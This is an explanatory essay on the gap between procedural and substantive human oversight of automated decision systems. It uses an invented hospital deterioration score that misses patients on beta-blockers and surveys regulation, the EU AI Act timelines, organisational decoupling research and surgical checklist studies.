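# Substantive and procedural oversight of AI in high-stakes organisations

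## What is the difference between having oversight procedures and having control?

Human oversight of AI means people supervising automated systems that make or shape decisions. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients who may soon become seriously ill, banks to decide on loans, insurers to judge claims, and public agencies to look for fraud. These decisions are consequential, meaning they materially affect a person's health, income, liberty or access to a service. Some of the systems learn patterns from data, some are older statistical formulas, and some only apply fixed rules. Most organisations that use them can name the people who supervise them and produce minutes and signatures, but this doesn't establish that those people could do anything about a system that had gone wrong.

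### An invented hospital

A hypothetical hospital has bought a statistical model that scores each ward patient's risk of deteriorating within the next day, based on pulse, blood pressure, temperature and recent blood tests. Nurses check patients every hour if their score passes a threshold and every eight hours otherwise. A committee approved the score before its launch, meets every three months to discuss it and receives a monthly dashboard. For each patient, a doctor ticks a box marked "score reviewed" before the monitoring plan takes effect.

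The score is wrong for patients who take beta-blockers, a common class of heart drug. These drugs slow the pulse, so a patient can become gravely ill without the racing heart that the model weights heavily. The score then stays low, so the nurse still comes every eight hours.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients in a month, 200 of them on beta-blockers, and that 100 patients deteriorate, 20 of them on beta-blockers. The score flags 72 of the 80 who are off the drug and 6 of the 20 who are on it. Its sensitivity, the share of true cases it flags, is therefore 90% for patients off the drug, 30% for patients on it, and 78% overall. It also raises 90 false positives, or false alarms, among the 900 patients who stay well. The hospital set a sensitivity target of 75%, so its dashboard shows the overall 78% in green.

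The doctor might step in for a patient who looks unwell, but for other patients the doctor's tick changes nothing. The screen shows a low score without the measurements behind it, and the doctor has thirty more patients to see before noon. The doctor may override the score and order hourly checks, but this requires a written justification and an available nurse. Most doctors know that beta-blockers slow the pulse, but they do not know how heavily the model weighs the pulse, and after months in which the score has mostly been right, they have stopped asking. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or to miss what the machine does not flag.

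The dashboard does no better, because it gives one sensitivity figure for all patients and nobody has asked for a breakdown by medicine. If the hospital opened a heart ward and patients on beta-blockers came to make up 40% of those who deteriorate, overall sensitivity would fall to 66% even if the software stayed the same. This is called drift, a change in a model's performance over time because the population, the data or the way people use the model has changed. The figure would now turn red, but the committee wouldn't know the cause.

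The committee approved the score based on the vendor's validation. Validation means testing whether a model works as intended, ideally on the hospital's own data and by people who did not build it. Here the vendor had tested its own model on patients elsewhere. If one committee member, a cardiologist, suspects the problem and raises it, the committee can only advise, and its next meeting is ten weeks away. The power to suspend the score belongs to the operations director, who chose it and also chairs the committee.

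### If the system were wrong

This hospital has procedural oversight, which means visible arrangements for supervising a system, such as committees, policies, sign-offs, reports and audits, whether or not they work. Substantive oversight can detect when a system is wrong or unsuitable and change what happens as a result. Oversight is substantive only if someone would find out that the system was wrong and the outcome would then be different. A researcher who discovers the beta-blocker problem and publishes it two years later has detected the error but changed nothing for this month's patients. A doctor with full power over the monitoring plan can change it, but has no reason to if nothing suggests that the score is wrong.

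The question has to be hypothetical because ordinary records do not show the answer. When the score is right, a doctor who studies every chart and one who approves it without looking tick the same box. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the reviewer accepts the system's output, could be 98% for both. The hospital can tell them apart only by the cases in which the score is wrong, and it does not know which those are unless someone looks for them or plants some.

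Control also comes in degrees. If doctors notice half of the wrong low scores, and get the monitoring changed in half of the cases they notice, they correct a quarter of the errors. If they noticed 90% but still got the monitoring changed in only half of those cases, 55% of the errors would still go through. Overrides can also be mistaken. A doctor who takes a patient off hourly checks despite a correct alert adds harm, which has to be subtracted from the benefit of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It distinguishes three levels of ambition. The least demanding is for people to take over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The next is to spot its errors while it seems to be working. The most demanding is to intervene on the bad outputs and leave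 the good ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would separately.

Control still normally needs procedures. Somebody has to collect outcomes before anyone can compare them with scores, and the authority to suspend a model at two in the morning is of little use unless someone has already settled who holds it. Gaube and colleagues begin their definition of human oversight with the word "deliberate" because an organisation has to appoint people to do it, train them and give them a place in its structure. A night nurse who distrusts the score and checks the heart patients anyway does more for them than the committee does, but only on the nights when that nurse works.

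### Watching and acting

Oversight, in the ordinary sense, is watching what a system does, while control is the capacity to start, limit, correct or stop it. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) trace the two words through management research, where control is the capacity to "initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action" and oversight means monitoring others' actions without taking part. They draw on a 2017 study of company boards by Cullen and Brennan, who found that writers used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably and concluded that boards cannot do all three.

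According to Manheim and Homewood, the people who run an AI system exercise control before or during its operation, while oversight happens afterwards or belongs to those who set policy. Oversight meant to prevent harm must therefore include a means of control. An anomaly alert, for example, prevents nothing unless the person who receives it can intervene. Oversight without control may still be useful. A bank that discovers a fraud the next day can sometimes reverse the payment, and a report on one hospital's accident may help another hospital prevent a similar one. But if a patient deteriorates unobserved overnight, nobody can go back and intervene. Manheim and Homewood treat the ability to detect failures as essential to every kind of oversight.

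They are sceptical of the phrase "human in the loop", which describes a person who must act before an automated process can continue. If that person only approves decisions the computer has already worked out, they argue, the human is a veneer over a process that is still automated. They cite the legal scholar Riikka Koulu's warning that such a role can become an "empty procedural shell", but they do not say that it must. A human in the loop can exercise real control if someone designs the arrangement for that purpose and can give a substantive argument that it works, which takes more than pointing out that a human is involved.

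Other writers define the terms differently. Gaube and colleagues count intervening as part of oversight, and so does European law. The choice of label matters little. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. One can describe it as a machine plus a separate overseer or as a single system that includes a person, and the inspector catches the same number of bad parts either way. The difference between watching and acting does matter, because an organisation may have only one and believe it has both.

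### What an overseer needs

For bank regulators in the United States, the difference is "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines this as critical analysis by objective experts who assess a model's risks and bring about appropriate changes, from the model's development through to its monitoring in use. The challengers need the expertise to make serious criticisms, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing and influence in the organisation to get something changed. Without expertise, they may approve a model they don't understand. If they answer to the model's builder, they have reasons not to look hard. Without standing, they may describe a problem accurately and still be unable to get it fixed.

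The Federal Reserve and the two agencies that issued the guidance with it also draw something close to the distinction between procedure and substance. In their view, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is, not on how the bank organises its risk department. They add that a sound model with accurate outputs can still carry high risk if people misapply it, which is why the definition of substantive oversight includes "unsuitable" as well as "wrong". How far the guidance has given banks control of their models is an empirical question. The definition of effective challenge mostly covers who the challenger is and her position in the bank, while other parts of the guidance cover what she can see.

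In safety engineering, Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) treats safety as a control problem and takes four conditions for control from control theory. A controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system's state, have a model of how the system works and responds, and be able to observe the system's state. A thermostat meets all four with a set temperature, a switch for the boiler, a built-in assumption that running the boiler warms the room, and a thermometer.

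Leveson emphasises the model condition because many accidents begin when a controller acts correctly on a false belief about the situation. The Mars Polar Lander's software mistook sensor noise for touchdown and shut off the descent engines while the craft was still above the surface. The captain of the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the mooring believing that the car deck doors were shut. Both controllers had the power to act. The hospital's doctor, who has the means and authority to order hourly checks, is in much the same position as the captain.

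Leveson also accounts for delays, which the bank regulators do not. A control action always lags. The controller may see measurements only at intervals, the command may take a while to have any effect, and the process itself may respond slowly. These delays limit how much of a disturbance anyone can correct. In the hospital, a fault that begins in January appears on a February dashboard and may reach a meeting in April. Leveson also thinks that no one can judge safety one component at a time. Whether a valve is safe depends on the plant it is in. Similarly, having an excellent doctor as the final reviewer does not make a process safe if it hides the inputs from the doctor.

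A controller in this sense may be a circuit, but a human overseer can get bored. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) ask what a person needs in order to oversee a system effectively. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that four things are each necessary and together sufficient.

- **Causal power** is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. Merely observing does not count. Neither do "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace where people ignore the overseer's actions by default.
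- **Epistemic access** is sufficient knowledge of the situation: enough to recognise the risk and to know an action that would reduce it. It need not be complete.
- **Self-control** is the ability to choose any available course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy it, and so can tedium. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which nothing ever happens will stop paying attention sooner or later, and the oversight lapses with the attention.
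- **Fitting intentions** means that the person wants to reduce the risk, weighing it sensibly against other interests. A racist who oversees an admissions system might have all the power and knowledge required and use them to push applicants of colour down the list.

On this account, anyone who meets the conditions of power, knowledge and self-control is morally responsible for reducing the risk, so Sterz and colleagues can shorten their definition to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The reverse implication is a problem for anyone who relies on sign-off boxes. If the hospital's doctor could not see what the score was based on, and had no other way to know it was wrong, ticking the box did not make the doctor morally responsible for the missed patient, though Sterz and colleagues note that legal responsibility may follow other rules. Gaube and colleagues describe the same arrangement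 from the organisation's side as an illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to do it.

Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave competence off their list of conditions. Being competent roughly means knowing what to do and being able to do it, so they treat competence as something that helps a person meet the other conditions, not as a separate one. This distinction is philosophically neat but slightly awkward for managers, since a hospital can hire for competence more easily than for epistemic access. They also admit that words like "sufficient" and "fitting" are vague, but defend the vagueness because overseeing a robot and overseeing an admissions office require different amounts of power and knowledge. They leave open how much is enough in a given setting, which a regulator or court will have to decide.

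Sterz and colleagues' account is most useful in explaining how the four conditions weaken in practice. Automation bias is most likely when a system is reliable, because it is then quite rational for a reviewer to attend to something else. A manager who must both hire the best candidates and guard against unfair rankings has two jobs that can conflict. A reviewer who has to file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand because they lack a good enough explanation for overriding it. Sterz and colleagues' argument is conceptual, and they call for empirical work to test parts of it. Experiments on reviewers provide evidence about how strong these effects are. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a later paper based on design workshops, matches the four conditions to features of a job, such as a stimulating task, autonomy and a sense that one's contribution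 matters. It concedes that good job design will not stop a person with conflicting interests, though it may make the right intentions more likely.

### What European law requires, and from when

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires much of this. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers (companies that develop AI systems or put them on the market) must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely.

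The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists the duties of the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

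A provider could satisfy Article 14 by delivering a system that a capable, rested and willing person could oversee. Article 26 covers whether the deployer employs such a person, but only its word "support" comes close to addressing whether that person has enough time. Independence is almost absent from both articles. The closest provision is a rule in Article 14 that two competent people must separately confirm an identification by certain biometric systems before the deployer acts on it, and that rule has exceptions for some policing, migration, border and asylum cases. Article 26 also allows financial institutions to meet the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules of financial services law.

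Sterz and colleagues compared their conditions with the version of the Act that the European Parliament approved in March 2024. They found most of the conditions reflected there, but in a loose collection of items at very different levels of detail. The Act's oversight article lists a stop button alongside a general duty to make the system's limits understandable. It mentions automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. It also covers understanding the system's output but not its input, which the hospital's doctor cannot see.

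Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and in force since 27 July 2026, changed the start dates. Both articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, and the hospital's score would probably fall into this group. A system already in use before its date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

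The same regulation lets the Commission limit Article 14, but not Article 26, for products where other EU law gives at least equal protection. It also weakened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Organisations must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. The regulation did not change the requirement that overseers of high-risk systems have the necessary competence.

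### Five requirements

Bank supervisors, a safety engineer, the European legislature, and a group of philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and computer scientists all want someone who understands the system and can change something, though they differ over the rest. Their agreement is more persuasive because they were not all answering the same question.

| Requirement | Federal Reserve | Leveson | Sterz and colleagues | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
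|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Comparison of outputs with real outcomes; continued monitoring | Observing the state of the system | Epistemic access | Monitoring; interpretable output |
| Competence | Expertise | A correct model of the system | Part of epistemic access | Competence and training |
| Authority | Standing and influence | Ability to affect the system | Causal power | Authority; override and stop |
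| Time | Not in the definition of effective challenge | Delays limit control | Needed for knowledge, and at the extreme for power | At most implied by "support" |
| Independence | Independence | No direct equivalent | Partly covered by fitting intentions | Almost absent |

The left-hand column is a workable common list. Information means that the overseer can see what the system did, on what inputs, and what happened afterwards, and can compare this with a stated standard for what counts as failure. That standard is Leveson's goal condition, and a hospital can set it badly. For example, a target of 75% sensitivity for all patients together permits the beta-blocker problem. Competence is the ability to recognise from the information that something is wrong. Sterz and colleagues treat information and competence as one condition, but in an organisation they fail separately. A cardiologist may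 lack the data, or a clerk may have the data but not know cardiology. Neither can oversee the system, but the remedies are different.

Authority is the power to change the outcome, including access to the staff or money the change requires. Time means the overseer can give each case enough attention and still respond before harm occurs. Independence means the overseer does not stand to lose by finding a fault. It is narrower than fitting intentions, since an independent person may still be lazy or malicious. But an organisation cannot inspect motives, while it can support independence by deciding who reports to whom.

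No one person needs all five. Gaube and colleagues expect oversight to work in layers. Their example is hospital radiology, where an AI tool helps to read scans. A radiologist corrects the report on a single patient, a system designer watches many cases for drift and retrains the model, and a compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. The layers work together only if people pass on what they know, so Gaube and colleagues count the communication channels between front-line and senior radiologists as part of the oversight.

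Between them, the staff of the invented hospital have nearly everything on the list, but it is never brought together before the patient deteriorates. The cardiologist has the competence. The hospital's records contain each patient's medicines and outcome, but nobody has combined them. The operations director has the authority but also a reason not to use it. The ward doctor has some competence and some authority, but neither the inputs nor the time to apply them.

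Suppose the hospital repairs only the information, by splitting the dashboard figure by medicine. The 30% for patients on beta-blockers appears at once, and the gap from 90% is far too wide to be chance, even on a single month's 20 cases. But the committee can still only advise, and between quarterly meetings the score will miss about 42 more of these patients. Now suppose the hospital also gives a safety officer who had no part in the purchase the power to act the same day. The officer could put every patient on beta-blockers on hourly checks until the vendor fixes the model. This would add 176 patients a month to the hourly checks to reach the 14 whom the score misses, or between 12 and 13 for each one, on wards where the existing alerts run at about two for each true case. An officer short of nurses might reasonably refuse, and ask doctors to examine those patients more closely instead.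 Either way, someone would have known about the fault and decided what to do about it.

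## Why do organisations build oversight that changes little?

Some oversight changes little because somebody wanted it that way, but everyone in the invented hospital could be sincere. Sociologists who study organisations explain such cases by the benefits a committee brings. It can bring its organisation money, trust and legal protection without ever changing a decision, and if it investigates thoroughly, it may find things that put those benefits at risk.

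### Structures that earn trust

Much of this research goes back to *Institutionalized Organizations* (Meyer and Rowan, 1977). Field researchers had repeatedly found that people broke rules, left decisions unimplemented and made inspections too vague to coordinate anything. These findings cast doubt on earlier theories that organisations acquire departments, rules and job titles to coordinate complicated work. If these formal structures did not coordinate the work, their spread needed another explanation.

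Meyer and Rowan looked for the explanation outside the organisation. Every modern society has settled ideas about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department or a safety programme. They call these ideas myths because people take them for granted without checking whether they work, though a myth in this sense may be true. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy. Funders, courts and the public accept it as competent, and it becomes harder to accuse of negligence. It gets these benefits however well or badly the new department or programme performs.

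The adopted rules then create problems, because general rules fit some cases badly and rules from different sources contradict each other. Managers who compared the formal structure closely with the work would only publish "a record of inefficiency and inconsistency". So organisations tend to keep the structure and the work apart, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. They delegate the work to professionals and leave them alone. They set goals that are hard to miss, such as treating patients instead of curing them. They keep data on results out of sight and make inspection ceremonial. Accreditors and trustees go along with this, accepting credentials at face value because they assume everyone is doing their job properly.

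Meyer and Rowan expected decoupling to be more likely where results are hard to appraise. By contrast, where customers can easily judge a product, a firm has to organise itself around making it well. The results of many automated decisions are hard to appraise. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans will learn which of its borrowers default, but it will never learn which of the people it refused would have repaid.

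Outside auditors often fail to close the gap. Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, explained why in his pamphlet *The Audit Explosion* (1994). An auditor cannot redo the work of a large organisation, so the auditor checks that the organisation has a system for controlling the work. At the invented hospital, the auditor would ask for the committee's minutes, the dashboard and the ticked boxes. All of them exist, so the hospital would pass without the auditor ever considering the question of beta-blockers. Organisations also learn to arrange their work so that it leaves records an auditor can check. How common this is remains uncertain. In *The audit society – second thoughts* (2000), Power conceded that many of his claims needed more empirical support and that researchers still had to show the growth of auditing was more than a British phenomenon.

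Safety researchers have found a similar substitution in industry. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", the activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from the "safety of work", the prevention of injury. A building site with no deaths this year may be safe or lucky, and it is very hard to show which. Its inspections and training sessions are easy to count, so organisations use them as evidence of safety instead. Rae and Provan therefore regard safety work as mainly a performance, though it may also prevent injuries.

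For *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) interviewed 12 mid-level and senior safety professionals every month for six months, and a researcher spent more than 240 hours observing on site. They sorted the professionals' work into four categories: showing outsiders that the organisation is safe, affirming that safety matters, running the rules and paperwork, and physically changing the workplace. They found plenty of the first three but an absence of work aimed at reducing the risks to workers. The professionals often could not say what a task was for, and when their advice conflicted with line managers' aims, the managers' aims came first. The sample was small, and two of the three researchers had also devised the theory behind these categories. Still, the participants were full-time specialists whose stated job was to prevent harm, which makes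 it less surprising when a busy doctor who is asked to tick a box fails to prevent it.

### When a court accepts the policy as proof

In American employment law, legitimacy helps employers win cases. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without saying how employers should comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, grievance procedures and written policies. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called such structures symbolic because they signal attention to the law whether or not they reduce discrimination. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a review of her book on the subject, describes practices that appear to prohibit discrimination but do little to change it.

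Edelman's distinctive claim is that organisations subject to the law helped to decide what counted as obeying it, a process Edelman calls legal endogeneity. In this account, as the structures spread, employers' lawyers reassured their clients that the structures would help in court, and then argued the same to judges. Many judges had run organisations or represented large ones before joining the bench, and they came to regard the structures as a sign of good faith.

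Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the idea on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They defined deference as a judge inferring from an organisational structure that no discrimination had occurred, without examining whether the structure was adequate. Deference rose over the period. It was most likely either when the plaintiff had little power or when the judge had to rule on something nobody can observe, such as the employer's intent.

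*When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose* (Krieger, Best and Edelman, 2015) found that employers were much more likely to win when the judge deferred to their procedures. The difference was larger among liberal judges, who were otherwise more inclined to favour employees. This is harder to explain as judges simply siding with business, but it does not show that deference caused the wins. A judge already persuaded by the employer's other evidence might mention the grievance procedure as one more reason, and a statistical model of written opinions can only partly rule that out.

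None of these cases concerned an algorithm, but an insurer could just as easily point to its human reviewers as proof of proper oversight. Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can legitimise bad systems in this way.

### Policy without practice, and practice without result

The gap described so far is mostly between what an organisation promises and what its staff do. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this policy–practice decoupling and think researchers have paid it too much attention. Demands for accountability have pushed organisations to do what their policies say. Bromley and Powell think a gap between means and ends is now more common and more consequential. In these cases, staff carry out the policy faithfully, but it does not achieve its purpose.

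The invented hospital could have either problem. Its policy says that a doctor reviews every score. If doctors tick the box without opening the chart, they are not following the policy, and a manager could discover this by timing the clicks. More enforcement would help with that problem but not with the second. Even if the hospital disciplined the worst offenders and every doctor complied, spending a full minute on every score, the doctors still could not see from the screen that a slow pulse is holding the score down, so the same patients on beta-blockers would go unwatched.

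Means–ends decoupling also tends to reinforce itself. According to Bromley and Powell, because nobody can see clearly whether the activity works, organisations build more complex internal structures to monitor it, keep reforming and often divert resources from their main goals. The hospital might respond to a missed patient by adding a second signature, then a working group on signatures, both of which take doctors away from the wards. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that researchers studying corporate responsibility need to find out how companies' programmes affect the environment and society, not only whether companies carry them out.

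### Blame for the nearest human

A reviewer who cannot change much may still be useful to the organisation after an accident, as someone to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, names this position after the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", the person nearest the machine takes blame that belongs elsewhere, despite having had limited control over the automated system's behaviour, and this protects the technological system.

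One of her main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. The plant used conventional automation, not machine learning. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct gauge for the water in the steam generator, so the operators inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps that the automatic system had started. Over a third of the uranium core melted. The plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that began the sequence and had chosen to keep the reactor running.

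Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* reported on its front page that the accident was mainly due to human error. The presidential commission that investigated described systemic problems at the plant, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that, without human failures, the accident would have been minor. Elish argues that the operators acted on false information from a control room that others had designed, and that the blame went no further than them. She does not claim that they did nothing wrong.

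Elish's later examples include self-driving cars. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the safety driver, whose job was to watch the system and take over in an emergency, faced a possible charge of vehicular manslaughter. Elish studies well-known accidents and their press coverage, which can show how blame falls on an operator but not how often this happens. She also says that crumple zones may arise by accident. An organisation that names a reviewer for every decision therefore gains protection from blame, but it may not have intended this. The reviewer may still notice the arrangement and learn to follow the system's output because that is the easiest choice to defend.

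### Vendors, budgets and risk categories

Much weak oversight has more ordinary causes, such as dependence on vendors. A hospital that buys its model relies on the vendor to explain how it works and what data went into it, and the vendor may regard both as trade secrets. For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, all at organisations that already used AI in their core business and seven at software companies. Ten raised the need for "blind faith" in the compliance of third parties. A deployer in that position may have a complete file of the vendor's assurances but be unable to check any of them.

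Organisations are also short of expertise, time and tools. Eight of the 15 interviewees mentioned a lack of tools for assessing AI, and six a lack of time or resources to test for bias and reduce it. Thirteen described a rush to adopt AI without properly considering the risks. Ten wanted clearer lines of responsibility, while three had seen their companies form AI councils or steering committees. Eleven thought that companies relied too much on good faith and assumptions, almost the same words Meyer and Rowan had used half a century earlier. The researchers recruited interviewees through their own professional networks and included no machine-learning engineers, so the counts show which problems came up but are weak evidence of how common those problems are in banks or hospitals.

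Finding a fault can also disadvantage the person who finds it. Two of the interviewees, both in computer security, reported that auditors face financial pressure to sign off compliance. At the invented hospital, a good override benefits the patient, but the doctor has to write a justification and search for a nurse. An organisation can therefore produce a very high agreement rate without telling anyone to agree.

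Rules that depend on risk categories also give organisations a reason to understate risk. The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, so an organisation can avoid the work by classifying its system as lower risk. Dutch auditors have warned about this in public bodies. The classification may be the most important decision in the process, and the people who make it are often those who would have to do the extra work if they rated the system high-risk.

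Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further and proposes that regulation itself can reduce control. In decoupling, a committee is merely disconnected from the work. In "governance inversion", adding the committee makes things worse. Frimpong suggests four mechanisms:

- **Fragmented authority:** a bank's lending model may answer to technology, compliance, legal, data and operations staff, with nobody clearly able to stop it.
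- **Symbolic expansion:** the bank adds advisory committees that have no veto.
- **Externalised control:** it remains accountable for the model while its vendor decides how the model changes.
- **Authority paralysis:** overlapping duties and fear of liability delay action in an emergency.

These are still hypotheses, because Frimpong sets out six propositions without testing them and says that they need testing across sectors. On this account, the effect should be strongest where systems are complex, vendors control them and internal authority was already weak. According to Frimpong's summary, an earlier mapping of AI governance roles by Frimpong and Botchey (2026) found that many are mainly advisory, under-resourced and poorly established. That finding fits the hypothesis, but it would also fit a simpler explanation, that organisations had little control over their AI before any regulator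 became involved. Telling the two apart would require measuring who can stop a system, and how fast, before and after a new rule takes effect. The AI Act's oversight duties do not apply yet, so there is still time to take the first measurement.

American employment law offers a counterexample to the strongest form of this idea. Krieger and colleagues cite Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), who compared how different diversity measures affected who became a manager. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little and may have harmed some groups. Agreements with a federal regulator that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion did raise the numbers of women and minorities in management. Here the outside rule worked because it tied the structure to a result the organisation had to answer for.

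### The case for procedure

Several of the writers whose work makes procedure seem empty also defended it. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They observed that people who publicly commit themselves to a structure often work hard behind the scenes to make sure things turn out well, and that this may serve an organisation better in the long run than close inspection. Power wrote in The Independent that audits, often very demanding ones, are needed because businesses and public bodies tend towards fraud and waste without strict external oversight. He objected that a narrow kind of audit had displaced other forms of accountability. Rae and Provan add that an organisation that did no safety work could not operate, because it could not convince outsiders that it was doing enough.

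Procedure also has value for the people affected by a decision. Someone who loses a benefit needs to know who decided, when, and on what grounds in order to appeal. If two claimants with the same circumstances get different answers, only a record will show it. A perceptive official who corrects the system's mistakes by instinct may do more good than a form does, but claimants whose cases go to other officials have no right to the same help. Even a procedure that has become a formality leaves useful records. A hospital can discover that its doctors approve scores in two seconds only because it requires them to register each approval.

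A structure built for show can also become useful. Tilcsik (2010), in *From Ritual to Reality*, studied a government agency in a post-communist country where a formal policy began as a display for outsiders and became working practice as people who believed in it joined the staff. Something similar could happen at the invented hospital. Its committee is weak, but it has scheduled meetings and a reason to ask the vendor for data, and the cardiologist could use both. Without the committee, the cardiologist would first have to persuade someone that the subject deserved a meeting. The argument's weakness is that it depends on the cardiologist. Until someone like that arrives, the committee takes up people's time and reassures everyone else.

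### The surgical checklist

A case from surgery involves no AI but tests these arguments unusually well, because researchers measured what happened to patients after hospitals adopted the same simple procedure in very different ways. The procedure, the World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist, has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. For example, they confirm the patient's identity, the operation, and whether the patient has had antibiotics.

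Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, introduced the checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, Manila and Ifakara in Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. Deaths in hospital fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. The share of patients who received all six safety measures the researchers tracked rose from 34% to 57%.

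Those are huge effects for a one-page checklist, and critics doubted that it had caused them. The study had no comparison hospitals, so other improvements in the same months could have contributed. The teams also knew that researchers were watching them. More than four in ten patients still did not receive all six measures afterwards, so a near halving of deaths seems large for the change in care that the researchers could document.

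Ontario then required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 operations in the three months before adoption with 106,370 in the three months after, at 101 hospitals. After adjustment for differences between patients, deaths within 30 days went from 0.71% to 0.65% and complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant. The results were compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds of dying to a 3% rise, so a benefit as large as the one reported in 2009 is very unlikely, though a smaller one is possible.

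Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in nearly all operations. In an editorial published with the study, the patient safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation was that many teams had not really used it. In his view, ticking the items does not protect a patient unless the team also carries them out, and learning to do that takes longer than three months. His explanation is policy–practice decoupling. The rival explanation concerns means and ends. Ontario's teams may have used the checklist properly, but in hospitals that already did most of what was on it, leaving few deaths for it to prevent. The 2009 results give this some support, since deaths at the four hospitals in richer countries fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a difference that could have been chance.

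A later trial suggests that wealth is not the whole explanation. Haugen and colleagues (2015), in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, introduced the checklist to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, which gave them the comparison group that the 2009 study lacked. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, though the overall fall in deaths was not significant. So the checklist can work in a rich country when hospitals introduce it carefully, and Leape's explanation for Ontario looks more plausible, at least for complications. Ontario's compliance figures are not enough to settle the matter, because a team that discussed every item would have filed the same report as a team that ticked them all afterwards.

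## Can the person who signs off catch the system's mistakes?

A surgical team working through a checklist can find out in seconds whether the patient has had antibiotics. Someone who signs off a risk score or a suggested diagnosis has no such fact to look up, and has to judge whether the computer is right before anyone knows how the case will turn out. Many lawmakers have assumed that people can do this.

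### What the rules ask of a reviewer

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) checked the assumption against the research. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings on how people should supervise government algorithms. These algorithms include simple scoring formulas as well as machine learning. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a computer makes alone. The best known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a "solely" automated decision that significantly affects them. Fourteen require discretion, so that a judge or social worker stays free to depart from the algorithm. Seven call for "meaningful" human input. None of the seven defines the word, but together they describe a reviewer who can disagree with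 the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all other relevant factors.

The restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to escape. An agency can add a person who approves whatever the computer produces, as some insurers' doctors have approved denials in bulk, and the decision is no longer legally "solely automated". Discretion gives reviewers real power, but Green concluded that people mostly use it badly. Police in London were free to disregard a live facial recognition system, yet they judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. The usual aids to "meaningful" review did not help much. In several experiments, explanations of an algorithm's output made people trust it more even when it was wrong, and automation bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify.

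Green also argues that these policies make bad algorithms easier to adopt. Officials who believe that a reviewer will catch the errors may approve a system they would otherwise reject, and can blame the reviewer later. The Austrian employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers receive. When critics objected, the service called it only a "second opinion" for its staff.

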